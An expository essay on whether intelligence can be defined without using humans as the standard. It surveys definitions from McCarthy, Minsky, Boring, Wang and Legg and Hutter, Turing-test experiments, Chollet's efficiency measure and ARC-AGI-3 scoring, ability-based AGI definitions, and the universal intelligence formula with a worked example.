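# Defining Intelligence Without Taking Humans as the Measure

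## How definitions of intelligence lean on people

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, solve problems and reach goals. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, in a field they named artificial intelligence (AI). Neither group has agreed on a definition. One difficulty is that people are the only undisputed example of high intelligence, so definitions of machine intelligence tend to be based on what people do, find hard or want.

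Researchers have responded in four main ways. Some accept people as the standard for measuring machines. Some ask how well a system reaches goals in any environment. Others look at how efficiently a system searches for solutions or learns new skills. Others would drop the word "intelligence" and report each ability separately.

The field of artificial intelligence has described its goals by reference to people since it got its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to spend two months of the summer of 1956 on the conjecture that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that has been described precisely enough. One aim was to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", a phrase that identifies the problems only by who can currently solve them. The joint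 part of the proposal also lists seven aspects of the AI problem, from automatic computers to randomness and creativity, but a definition of intelligence is not among them.

Two other wordings became standard, and both appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy, the mathematician who coined the field's name, wanted machines to behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted them to do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Darling's *artificial intelligence* dates Minsky's sentence to 1968. Textbook writers adopted the formula. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a list kept by the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, has two examples from 1971 alone, one of them Nils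 Nilsson's "tasks normally requiring human intelligence".

Under each of these definitions, we judge what a machine has done by whether a person would need intelligence to do it. The person may need intelligence for reasons that apply only to people. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in her head impresses us because human memory is small and unreliable. A pocket calculator gets the same product by a fixed routine, and hardly anybody calls it intelligent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that McCarthy and Minsky leave open the original philosophical question of whether behaviour that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine.

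McCarthy knew that definitions of intelligence depended on humans, and he didn't like it. In a 1974 book review, which Rapaport also lists, he already wanted AI researchers to study problem solving independently of how animals or humans do it. Yet when McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't relate it to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet". His own definition on the same page, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", doesn't mention humans. The word "computational" limits it to thinking and leaves out the muscle, money and luck that also help people reach goals. But he admitted that nobody could yet characterize in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. Without that characterization, we fall back on humans, the one case where we feel sure.

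### Five terms

Arguments about machine intelligence slide easily between several neighbouring ideas, so it helps to fix them with a case each.

*Intelligence* provisionally means the ability to solve problems or reach goals. A chess program that plays at grandmaster level has some, and McCarthy called such programs "somewhat intelligent". *Agency* means acting to bring about outcomes, and it ranges from carrying out a task on request to pursuing standing goals of one's own. A heat-seeking missile has a little agency, because it steers towards its target, but almost no intelligence. *Human-likeness* is resemblance to people in behaviour or inner workings, at any level of ability. A program can be human-like enough to pass for a person without having much intelligence or agency. McCarthy noted that rather dumb programs had fooled some people in restricted versions of the Turing test, where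 a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation.

*Anthropocentrism* is taking human abilities, tasks or ways of working as the standard for judging other systems. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) criticizes journalists for rating AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams, as though a score meant the same thing for a program as for a student. *Anthropomorphism* is crediting a system with human traits, such as wishes or feelings, without sufficient evidence. If someone holds dry ice against a thermostat's sensor and the furnace comes on, it would be anthropomorphism to conclude that the thermostat felt cold. Saying that it "thinks" the room is cold probably isn't anthropomorphism if "thinks" is shorthand for the state of the sensor, and we would find it hard to talk about computers without such shorthand.

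The last two errors often have opposite effects on how people judge a machine. Anthropocentrism can lead an examiner to mark it down for lacking a human skill it doesn't need, while anthropomorphism can lead a user to see a mind in it because it chats nicely.

### Definitions that go in a circle

People who say that we can only define intelligence by reference to ourselves may be making any of three complaints. The most common is that the definitions are circular.

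In *Intelligence*, a one-page chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1985), Minsky argues with an imaginary critic. Minsky offers what he takes to be the ordinary meaning, "the ability to solve hard problems". The critic asks what "hard" means. Building the pyramids took a great deal of human intelligence, and coral animals build on a far larger scale, so the critic asks whether corals are intelligent. Minsky replies that corals, orioles and beavers don't work anything out; they use procedures that evolution found and stored in their genes. The critic says evolution must then be intelligent, since it solved the problem. Minsky disagrees because people also use the word "intelligence" to suggest speed and efficiency, and evolution is too slow.

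Both replies are good. One adds the condition that the system must find the solution itself, and the other that it must do so reasonably fast. But Minsky never defines "hard". He comes closest when he refers to problems "we consider difficult".

Whether Minsky's definition is circular depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem is one that takes intelligence to solve, the definition is circular and empty. If it is one that people find hard, the definition has content, but the content is a fact about people, and a Martian with a differently built brain could use the same definition and draw the line somewhere else. Minsky seems to have accepted the second reading. He proposed that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of our problem-solving processes we don't yet understand, and he expected its meaning to keep changing as psychology advanced, much as "the unexplored regions of Africa"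 shrank with each expedition. Rapaport's list includes a similar definition from the AI researcher Bertram Raphael, for whom AI was a collective name for the problems we can't yet solve properly by computer. These definitions are shrewd descriptions of how people talk, but they are no use for ranking two machines, since the ranking would change as people learned more about how problems are solved.

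In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the American psychologist Edwin Boring (1923) wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." This is an operational definition, one that says what a thing is by saying how to measure it. It has content even though it looks circular, because a test is a printed battery of tasks with a time limit, which an examiner can administer without any theory of intelligence. Boring started with this definition because he had some regularities in test scores to report. Adults can't change their scores much however hard they try. A second test ranks people in approximately the same order as the first. Separate tasks within a battery correlate with one another less well than whole batteries do, which Boring explained by supposing that each task draws on a special ability plus a "common factor", and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. He called the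 definition narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", and meant the definition to serve only until observation allowed them to extend it.

The real weakness of Boring's definition is that all its regularities were found among people, not that it is circular. Boring himself was careful about this. Experimenters of his day tested animals with mazes and puzzle boxes, but he refused to count those as intelligence tests in his sense until somebody had shown that the scores correlated with what the human tests measure. The same caution applies to computers, as an example from McCarthy shows. The length of the digit string a child can repeat back correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities. Even a feeble computer can repeat back an enormous string, and we learn nothing about its other abilities from that.

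One can also argue for tolerating some circularity. In *Defining intelligence*, a short note in his computer files, McCarthy (1983) doubted that AI needed a definition at all, but suggested that an intelligent entity is "good at" "understanding" what it "observes" about the situation in which it must act. He put the words in quotation marks because he had no independent definition for any of them. They explain one another and connect with behaviour only as a group. He compared this with physics, where nobody tries to define the charmed quark by a single measurement. I think the comparison is fair about science in general but generous to his definition, which relates its terms in two sentences, while physicists have equations connecting their undefined terms.

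### Generalizing from one example

A second complaint is that we have a sample of one. From a single case nobody can tell which features are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of being a primate with a mouth and a childhood. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, gives a neat way to see the problem. Describe any agent over a stretch of time by three sequences: the percepts P it takes in, the internal states S it passes through, and the actions A it performs. Write H for a human and C for a computer:

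H = ⟨P_H, S_H, A_H⟩ and C = ⟨P_C, S_C, A_C⟩

A definition of AI is then a choice of what "C ≈ H" means. The strictest choice requires C to resemble H in all three components, which leads to simulating the brain. If the requirement on S is dropped, the machine's inner workings can be anything, as long as it responds as a person would. If the requirement on A is loosened, the machine need not even act like a person, only perform as well as one in some respect. Studying H more closely won't tell us which definition to choose.

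Still, many good concepts began with someone pointing at an example, which let people discuss the concept before they had settled what else it covered. Temperature is the standard case of a concept that began with human sensation and is now used to correct it. People first sorted things into hot and cold by touch. Then they noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises and falls roughly in line with how hot things feel, and they came to trust the tube over the hand. An iron railing and a wooden bench that have stood outside all night feel very different, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. We now say that the hand is wrong, because it responds to how fast heat leaves the skin. Physicists later explained temperature by the motion of molecules, and the scale now extends far beyond what a hand could survive.

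Starting from people does no harm if measures of intelligence develop as thermometers did. But people came to trust thermometers because different thermometers gave matching readings on all sorts of material, and intelligence tests have nothing like that record outside our own species. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight whether they occur in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, and that an intelligence test is a quite different sort of measure.

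### Can intelligence define itself?

The remaining, more philosophical complaint is that defining anything takes intelligence, so we can't define intelligence without presupposing it.

A definition is circular when the reader must already understand a word in order to follow its definition, so using intelligence to write a definition of intelligence doesn't make the definition circular. Linguists write grammars of English in English, and eye surgeons use their eyes to examine eyes. McCarthy counted the reflexive power of language as a strength. In his research statement for the Dartmouth project, in the longer text by McCarthy and colleagues, he observed that English can set up any other language within itself and that its users can refer to themselves in it, and he complained that no formal language yet described had those properties. Even if no mind can hold a complete model of itself,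 a definition is much less than a complete model, and we can define digestion, for example, without listing the enzymes.

One mistake we make in studying intelligence is to judge how difficult a task is by how much effort we feel. Long multiplication feels hard, so it seems to require intelligence, while recognizing a face feels effortless. In a 1985 newsgroup post that Rapaport preserves, the programmer Wm Leler pointed out that even infants recognize faces and that nobody had an algorithm for it. Two decades later, McCarthy likewise observed that programs had some abilities that children don't develop until their teens but lacked some that two-year-olds have. He attributed this to programmers being able to put in only the mechanisms they understand. Presumably we understand least the mechanisms that run without our noticing.

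These are programmers' observations, not measurements of difficulty, and computers have since learned to recognize faces. But a few clear cases are enough to show that how hard a task feels to us doesn't reliably indicate how much machinery it requires. They also raise a problem for Minsky's "hard problems", because our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which problems are hard.

### What would make a definition good

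If every definition needs a starting point, we need a way to compare definitions that doesn't rely only on taste. Wang takes his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability" in 1950. Carnap thought that replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one has no right answer, though some answers are more satisfactory than others. He required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

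Similarity means that the definition should fit most of the cases where people already use the word. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but which nobody would accept. Yet Carnap allowed considerable differences from existing usage when they made a concept more fruitful, meaning that it supported more true general statements. For example, the old word "fish" covered whales and seals, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could say more that was true in general about the animals it covered. For AI, Wang adds that a fruitful definition should guide the people building a system on which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.

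Wang also sets lower and upper limits on similarity. A definition that excludes an ordinary human being no longer defines intelligence. One that depends on human biology or history rules out non-human intelligence by definition, and one that admits every sorting program is too broad to be useful. He tries to avoid these problems with his own proposal, which concerns adaptation under scarce knowledge and resources.

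The requirements sort the definitions above fairly well. Boring's is exact and was fruitful for psychologists studying people, but it is narrower than ordinary usage and can't be applied to machines without changes. Minsky's "hard problems" is simple and close to ordinary usage, but very inexact. The requirements are less helpful beyond this because they conflict, and Wang concedes that each researcher weighs them subjectively.

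Intelligence may not turn out like temperature, because nobody has shown that the word names a single concept. Carnap found that his colleagues were trying to define two different concepts under the word "probability", the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both.

Legg and Hutter (2007) are more hopeful. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* brings together some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They argue that many of these have the same meaning in different words, and they extract three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different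 goals and environments. They combine these features into their own summary, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

The 70 definitions do overlap, but this is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because dictionary writers and psychologists were mostly describing the same species and so were likely to agree. Some entries also don't fit the pattern. Several psychologists list faculties such as memory, imagination and judgement without mentioning a goal, and Anne Anastasi ties intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture.

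Among the 18 definitions from AI researchers, only McCarthy's explicitly mentions people, and only to say that they, many animals and some machines have intelligence. But another entry, from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1976, omits a reference to people that was in the original sentence. The entry begins partway through, at the words about behaviour appropriate to the ends of the system. Wang quotes the sentence from its start, where Newell and Simon say they mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action".

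## The case for measuring machines against people

Newell and Simon's reference to human action is worth defending. A measurement has to be compared with something, and if a program scores 340 on a new test, nobody knows whether that is a good score until somebody reports what a person scores. Psychologists have spent a century testing people, discarding questions that didn't work and publishing tables of where each score falls in the population, but no such table exists for octopuses or for minds in general.

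People who buy machines are often choosing between a machine and a person. A hospital manager considering a program to read X-rays wants to know whether it misses more fractures than the radiologists she employs, and she couldn't learn that from a score in abstract units. Comparing machines with people also lets us compare machines that do different tasks. A chess rating and a translation program's error rate are in different units, but we can work out what share of people each machine beats.

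One can accept the case for measuring machines against people without believing that people are the highest form of intelligence. James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower because his customers owned horses, which doesn't mean he thought the horse was an ideal engine. Supporters of a human standard disagree mostly about whether to compare how the machine talks, how quickly it learns, or how many human abilities it has.

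### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known way to measure machines against people in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Nobody has to define intelligence first, and the interrogator can bring up any subject, including poetry, chess and arithmetic. Turing argued that if we can't tell the two apart, it is inconsistent to call the person intelligent but not the machine.

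Turing saw that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thought in a very unhuman way. He called this a strong objection but set it aside because it wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well. On this view, passing is evidence of intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the objection much more forcefully in a 1990 paper on the limits of the Turing test. He described a Nordic island whose inhabitants know only one flying animal, the seagull. The island's philosophers can't agree on what flight is, so they track a seagull on one radar screen and a candidate on another, and say the candidate flies if nobody can tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail, because the test detects seagulls rather than flight in general.

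French argued that Turing's game likewise detects whether the witness has lived a human life. An interrogator could ask how well "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most people find the name terrible because of associations between sounds and meanings that they picked up unconsciously over the years, and a brilliant machine with a different history would have no reason to agree. French expected such questions to expose any machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, have cast doubt on that prediction because they learn many of these associations from human writing. But he seems to have been right about what the game detects, and the best evidence comes from an experiment in which a machine passed.

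Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid studies, play Turing's three-party game. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen for up to five minutes with a fellow participant and an AI system, then chose which one was human. The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models played both with a bare instruction to convince the interrogator and with a longer prompt that gave them a persona. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine over the real person this often:

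| AI witness | Without persona | With persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% | not tried |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tried |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves off full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Adopting it didn't make GPT-4.5 better at solving problems. If anything, the model had to hide what it could do, because the 19-year-old wasn't supposed to know much about the world. Interrogators still judged the model human twice as often, because it had become more humanlike. Similarly, ELIZA, which follows a small set of canned rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

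Interrogators weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests "humanlikeness".

The best defence of the result is that a machine can't win a three-party game merely by seeming plausible, because it has to seem more human than an actual person who is trying to seem human. A model that can take on a character from a page of instructions also has a flexible ability. Whether a model passed depends on the threshold. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without the persona, since interrogators were right 64% of the time.

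So the game measures intelligence poorly, but it is a good test of what Jones and Bergen call substitutability, which is whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That matters a great deal to a company that wants to automate its customer chats, or to a bank worried about impostors.

### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, kept the comparison with people but changed what he compared. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he starts from the observation that skill at a task is something a developer can buy. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data, a program can become superb at chess without being able to do anything else. Chollet therefore measures skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it is given. Leaving out some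 weighting, his formula is:

intelligence = average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The *scope* is the set of tasks that count. *Priors* are anything in the system that helps with the task before it starts, such as a chess program's book of openings. *Experience* is the useful information the system gets while practising. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test departs from the practice. If the best solution to the practice examples also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit, however well it performs.

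Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 1 at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors worth 0.1. The program that needed experience worth 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The one that needed experience worth 0.5 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, although someone who saw only their finished play would have rated the two programs equal.

Chollet defines the last three terms by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly. Its practical use is to show test designers what they have to control.

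Chollet's argument for a human scope starts from the claim that no learner does better than the rest across all possible tasks, so a measure has to say which tasks it covers. Human intelligence has a limited scope too. For example, Chollet notes that people can draw a nearly shortest route through a set of towns by eye but do badly at finding the longest one, although the two problems are mathematically similar. Human tasks are also the ones we understand well enough to write tests for. And if the comparison is with people, the machine should start from priors like theirs, or the test will reward whoever built in the most knowledge.

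The argument establishes that we need some scope, and it gives good practical reasons for choosing the human scope. But a shipping company could use the same formula with warehouse tasks as the scope without being wrong.

Others doubt that learning is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, gives the sharper example of a language model that answers a certain kind of problem correctly and is then frozen so that it can never learn again. Ng would still call it intelligent about those problems. This probably matches everyday usage, since we don't stop calling an old judge intelligent when he stops taking in new law. But Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting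 how a machine will cope with a problem that nobody prepared it for.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet built a set of puzzles to go with his theory, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains the series. The foundation's stated target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with broad ability. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

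The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest version, a collection of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and click cells, but gets no instructions and has to work out how to play, and what counts as winning, by trying things. The design follows Chollet's terms closely. To equalize priors, the designers used only ideas they consider basic to human thinking, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out words, numbers and cultural signs. To keep generalization difficulty high, they made each game unlike existing ones and kept most of the new games secret. They use the number of moves as a proxy for experience.

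Scoring depends on human move counts. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on first contact. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few moves they used and takes the one in the middle as the baseline (third place if four or five finished). If that person needed *h* moves and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for the level is

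(*h* ÷ *a*)²

The score squares the ratio of the person's moves to the machine's, so a machine that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. In official runs, the foundation stops the machine at five times the person's moves. Squaring penalizes systems that rely on trial and error. A machine that beats the person gets a little extra credit, capped so that one lucky shortcut can't inflate the average. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a machine that matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck earns 1/15 of the marks, or about 7%.

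When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A machine would score roughly that if it finished only the first level of one game out of thirteen, at human speed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that by early September the model had reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter.

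A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game and passes on its moves. On the Standard harness, the model has to write notes to itself to remember its plans. The Provider Adapter lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than at its maximum setting on the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

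ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models, which is fair because they all work under the same conditions. The adapter seems better suited to comparing models with people, because a human player remembers her reasoning from one move to the next.

More recently, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, or 100% with an adapter. These figures come from one short article on a little-known technology site, so they need confirming.

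The foundation's designers had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people, even after the machines could solve the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers could see that they had been wrong because they compared move counts with people's instead of scoring only completion.

Efficiency depends on which resource one counts. Astra was at least as efficient as people when measured by moves, which exclude the model's internal reasoning, however long it goes on. It was far less efficient when measured by money. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize says it paid human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

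The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it is planning harder tests. Its definition of AGI hasn't changed, although the harder tests can look like a change of standard, and the foundation's own paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Each test covers only a sample of the skills that a human can acquire, so passing one doesn't show that a machine would pass the rest. But nobody has said how many samples would be enough.

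### Scoring machines ability by ability

Another approach is to list what people can do and check the machine against every item. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does this, defining AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the breadth and the depth of its abilities.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from correlations among people's test scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the model's three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests of the past thirty years follow this model. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests for machines and score ten broad abilities, weighted equally,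 for a total in which 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both models' scores were very uneven, high for knowledge and very low for storing new long-term memories.

A plain sum hides such gaps. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would total 90%, even if the tenth were the ability to form new memories, without which a person would need help to get through the day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore proposes ways of averaging in which a very low score reduces the total more than it would in a plain sum.

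The unevenness also weakens the claim that human tests are already calibrated. Boring's caution about maze tests for animals applies here, because human abilities tend to be correlated and the uneven profiles suggest that a machine's are not. Each separate score still compares the machine with people, but the total predicts much less about a machine than it would about a person.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold and grades systems by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces much of the scale. The performance levels run from 0, meaning no AI, to 5, meaning a system that outperforms all humans. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require performance at or above the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. Because generality is graded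 separately, the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo can both be at level 4 in a narrow field, while the table lists no general system at that level.

Levels of performance suit employers better than a single pass mark, since some jobs need an expert and others only need someone competent. But the levels don't specify which tasks a general system has to do. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), partly addresses this with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, an approach similar to that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

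### Which humans?

These standards compare machines with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, DeepMind mostly chose skilled adults, and the ARC Prize Foundation chose the median person among those who finished the level. One could equally choose the average adult, the best person alive, or humanity as a whole.

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify DeepMind's levels of AGI as a "purportedly deflationary" account, one that starts from a neutral-sounding aim such as giving researchers a common language. They object that such definitions treat AGI as a technical matter when somebody has chosen which abilities and which people matter. The choice of comparison group is a clear example, because choosing a well-educated adult makes schooling part of the standard.

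The choice also changes the results. The foundation says that people can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is true in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person doesn't necessarily get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a figure like this is to be expected because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's preferred settings, which is about four-fifths of the average tester's score and well under half of what the baseline player would get.

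The foundation also records an even harder standard, a composite playthrough made from the fewest moves anyone needed on a first run of each level. No single person played that well, so a machine could fall short of the composite and still be better than every individual who took part. Claiming that a machine is better than any human is therefore different from claiming that it is better than humanity as a whole.

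Turing's game has the same problem. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against Prolific workers but only 45% against undergraduates, who shared a campus and could ask each other about it.

The natural reply to the objection that people vary is to name the comparison group. Horses vary too, so Watt fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, and a buyer with unusually strong horses could do the conversion himself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly because it names its comparison group and uses tests with population norms. A company that announces human-level AI can then be held to the standard of a well-educated adult. The 2025 models fail because they would have to match that adult in every broad ability.

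Stating which group of people machines are measured against completely answers the charge of vagueness. It doesn't answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who could say that the choice of group is still a value judgement. They would be right, but that is a reason to argue openly about the choice, which is much easier once it has been stated.

A comparison group can be stated and still be wrong for the purpose. Many ordinary adults would fall short of a well-educated adult on some of the ten abilities, but it would be absurd to conclude that they lack general intelligence. Using the standard to define what it is to have general intelligence therefore breaks Wang's rule that no definition may exclude an ordinary human being. The standard works better as a milestone for machines, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues mainly use it.

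Level 5, the top of the scale, covers any system that beats everyone, so two such systems get the same grade even if one is far more able. Ng makes a similar point about tests that use human judges, and thinks Turing's test works best for machines at or below human level. Judges can't reliably confirm that an answer is correct to a finer margin than they can detect.

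## The case for a universal definition: reaching goals in any environment

An IQ score gives a person's standing within a population. It wouldn't help to rank machines that outperform every human, because the population of machines keeps changing as technology advances. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale that could score a fly, a dog, a person or a program regardless of how others perform.

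Legg and Hutter still began with people, comparing ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all from individual psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about adapting oneself to circumstances. W. V. Bingham wrote about solving new problems, and David Wechsler wrote about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Emphasizing adaptation and new problems implies that the person doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter summarized these ten definitions the same way they summarized their larger collection, as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

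The universal definition describes intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities a system has, without listing particular ones such as reasoning and planning. An octopus or a program could therefore count as intelligent for reaching its goals by means that people lack.

### The formula

To express the phrase mathematically, they borrowed a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent, meaning whatever is being tested, takes turns with an environment, which sends it an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins she should always guess one head, but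 an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change her guess.

The definition uses rewards because an examiner can't explain a task to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward them for getting it right. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

The formula for universal intelligence adds up the agent's success over all environments:

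Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent.
- π is the agent, described only by its behaviour: given everything that has happened so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, which in the same way gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1.
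- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over chance.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends somewhat on the reference machine, the computer or language in which one writes the program.
- Σ means that we add up the results.

The limit on total reward determines how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every move, while another explores for 80 moves, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every move. After 100 moves the explorer has 36 and the other agent has about 90, but after 1,000 moves the explorer has 936 and the other has about 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a cut-off that would decide which agent scored higher. If an environment can give out only 1 unit of reward in total, the way it spreads that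 reward over time determines how much an early success counts.

The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. The weights must be unequal because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58. An IQ examiner would mark 58 wrong, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that we consider using the razor intelligent.

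Intelligent choices can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" Saying "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so any sensible player says "Yes" to the thirteenth, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Adding up results over many environments reduces the effect of that kind of luck.

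*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it. The formula also makes no reference to people, yet the argument for it relies partly on the IQ example, which shows only what human examiners reward in human candidates. That is weak support for a measure meant to cover all possible minds.

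### A small example

Suppose that only three environments existed, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.4375 | 0.4875 |

Agent A's total is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, and B's is 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875. B ranks higher even though it does badly in two of the three environments and A does moderately well in all of them. This seems inconsistent with defining intelligence by success in "a wide range of environments". Using only three environments exaggerates the effect, but the full formula also lets a large gain in a very simple environment outweigh losses in several complicated ones.

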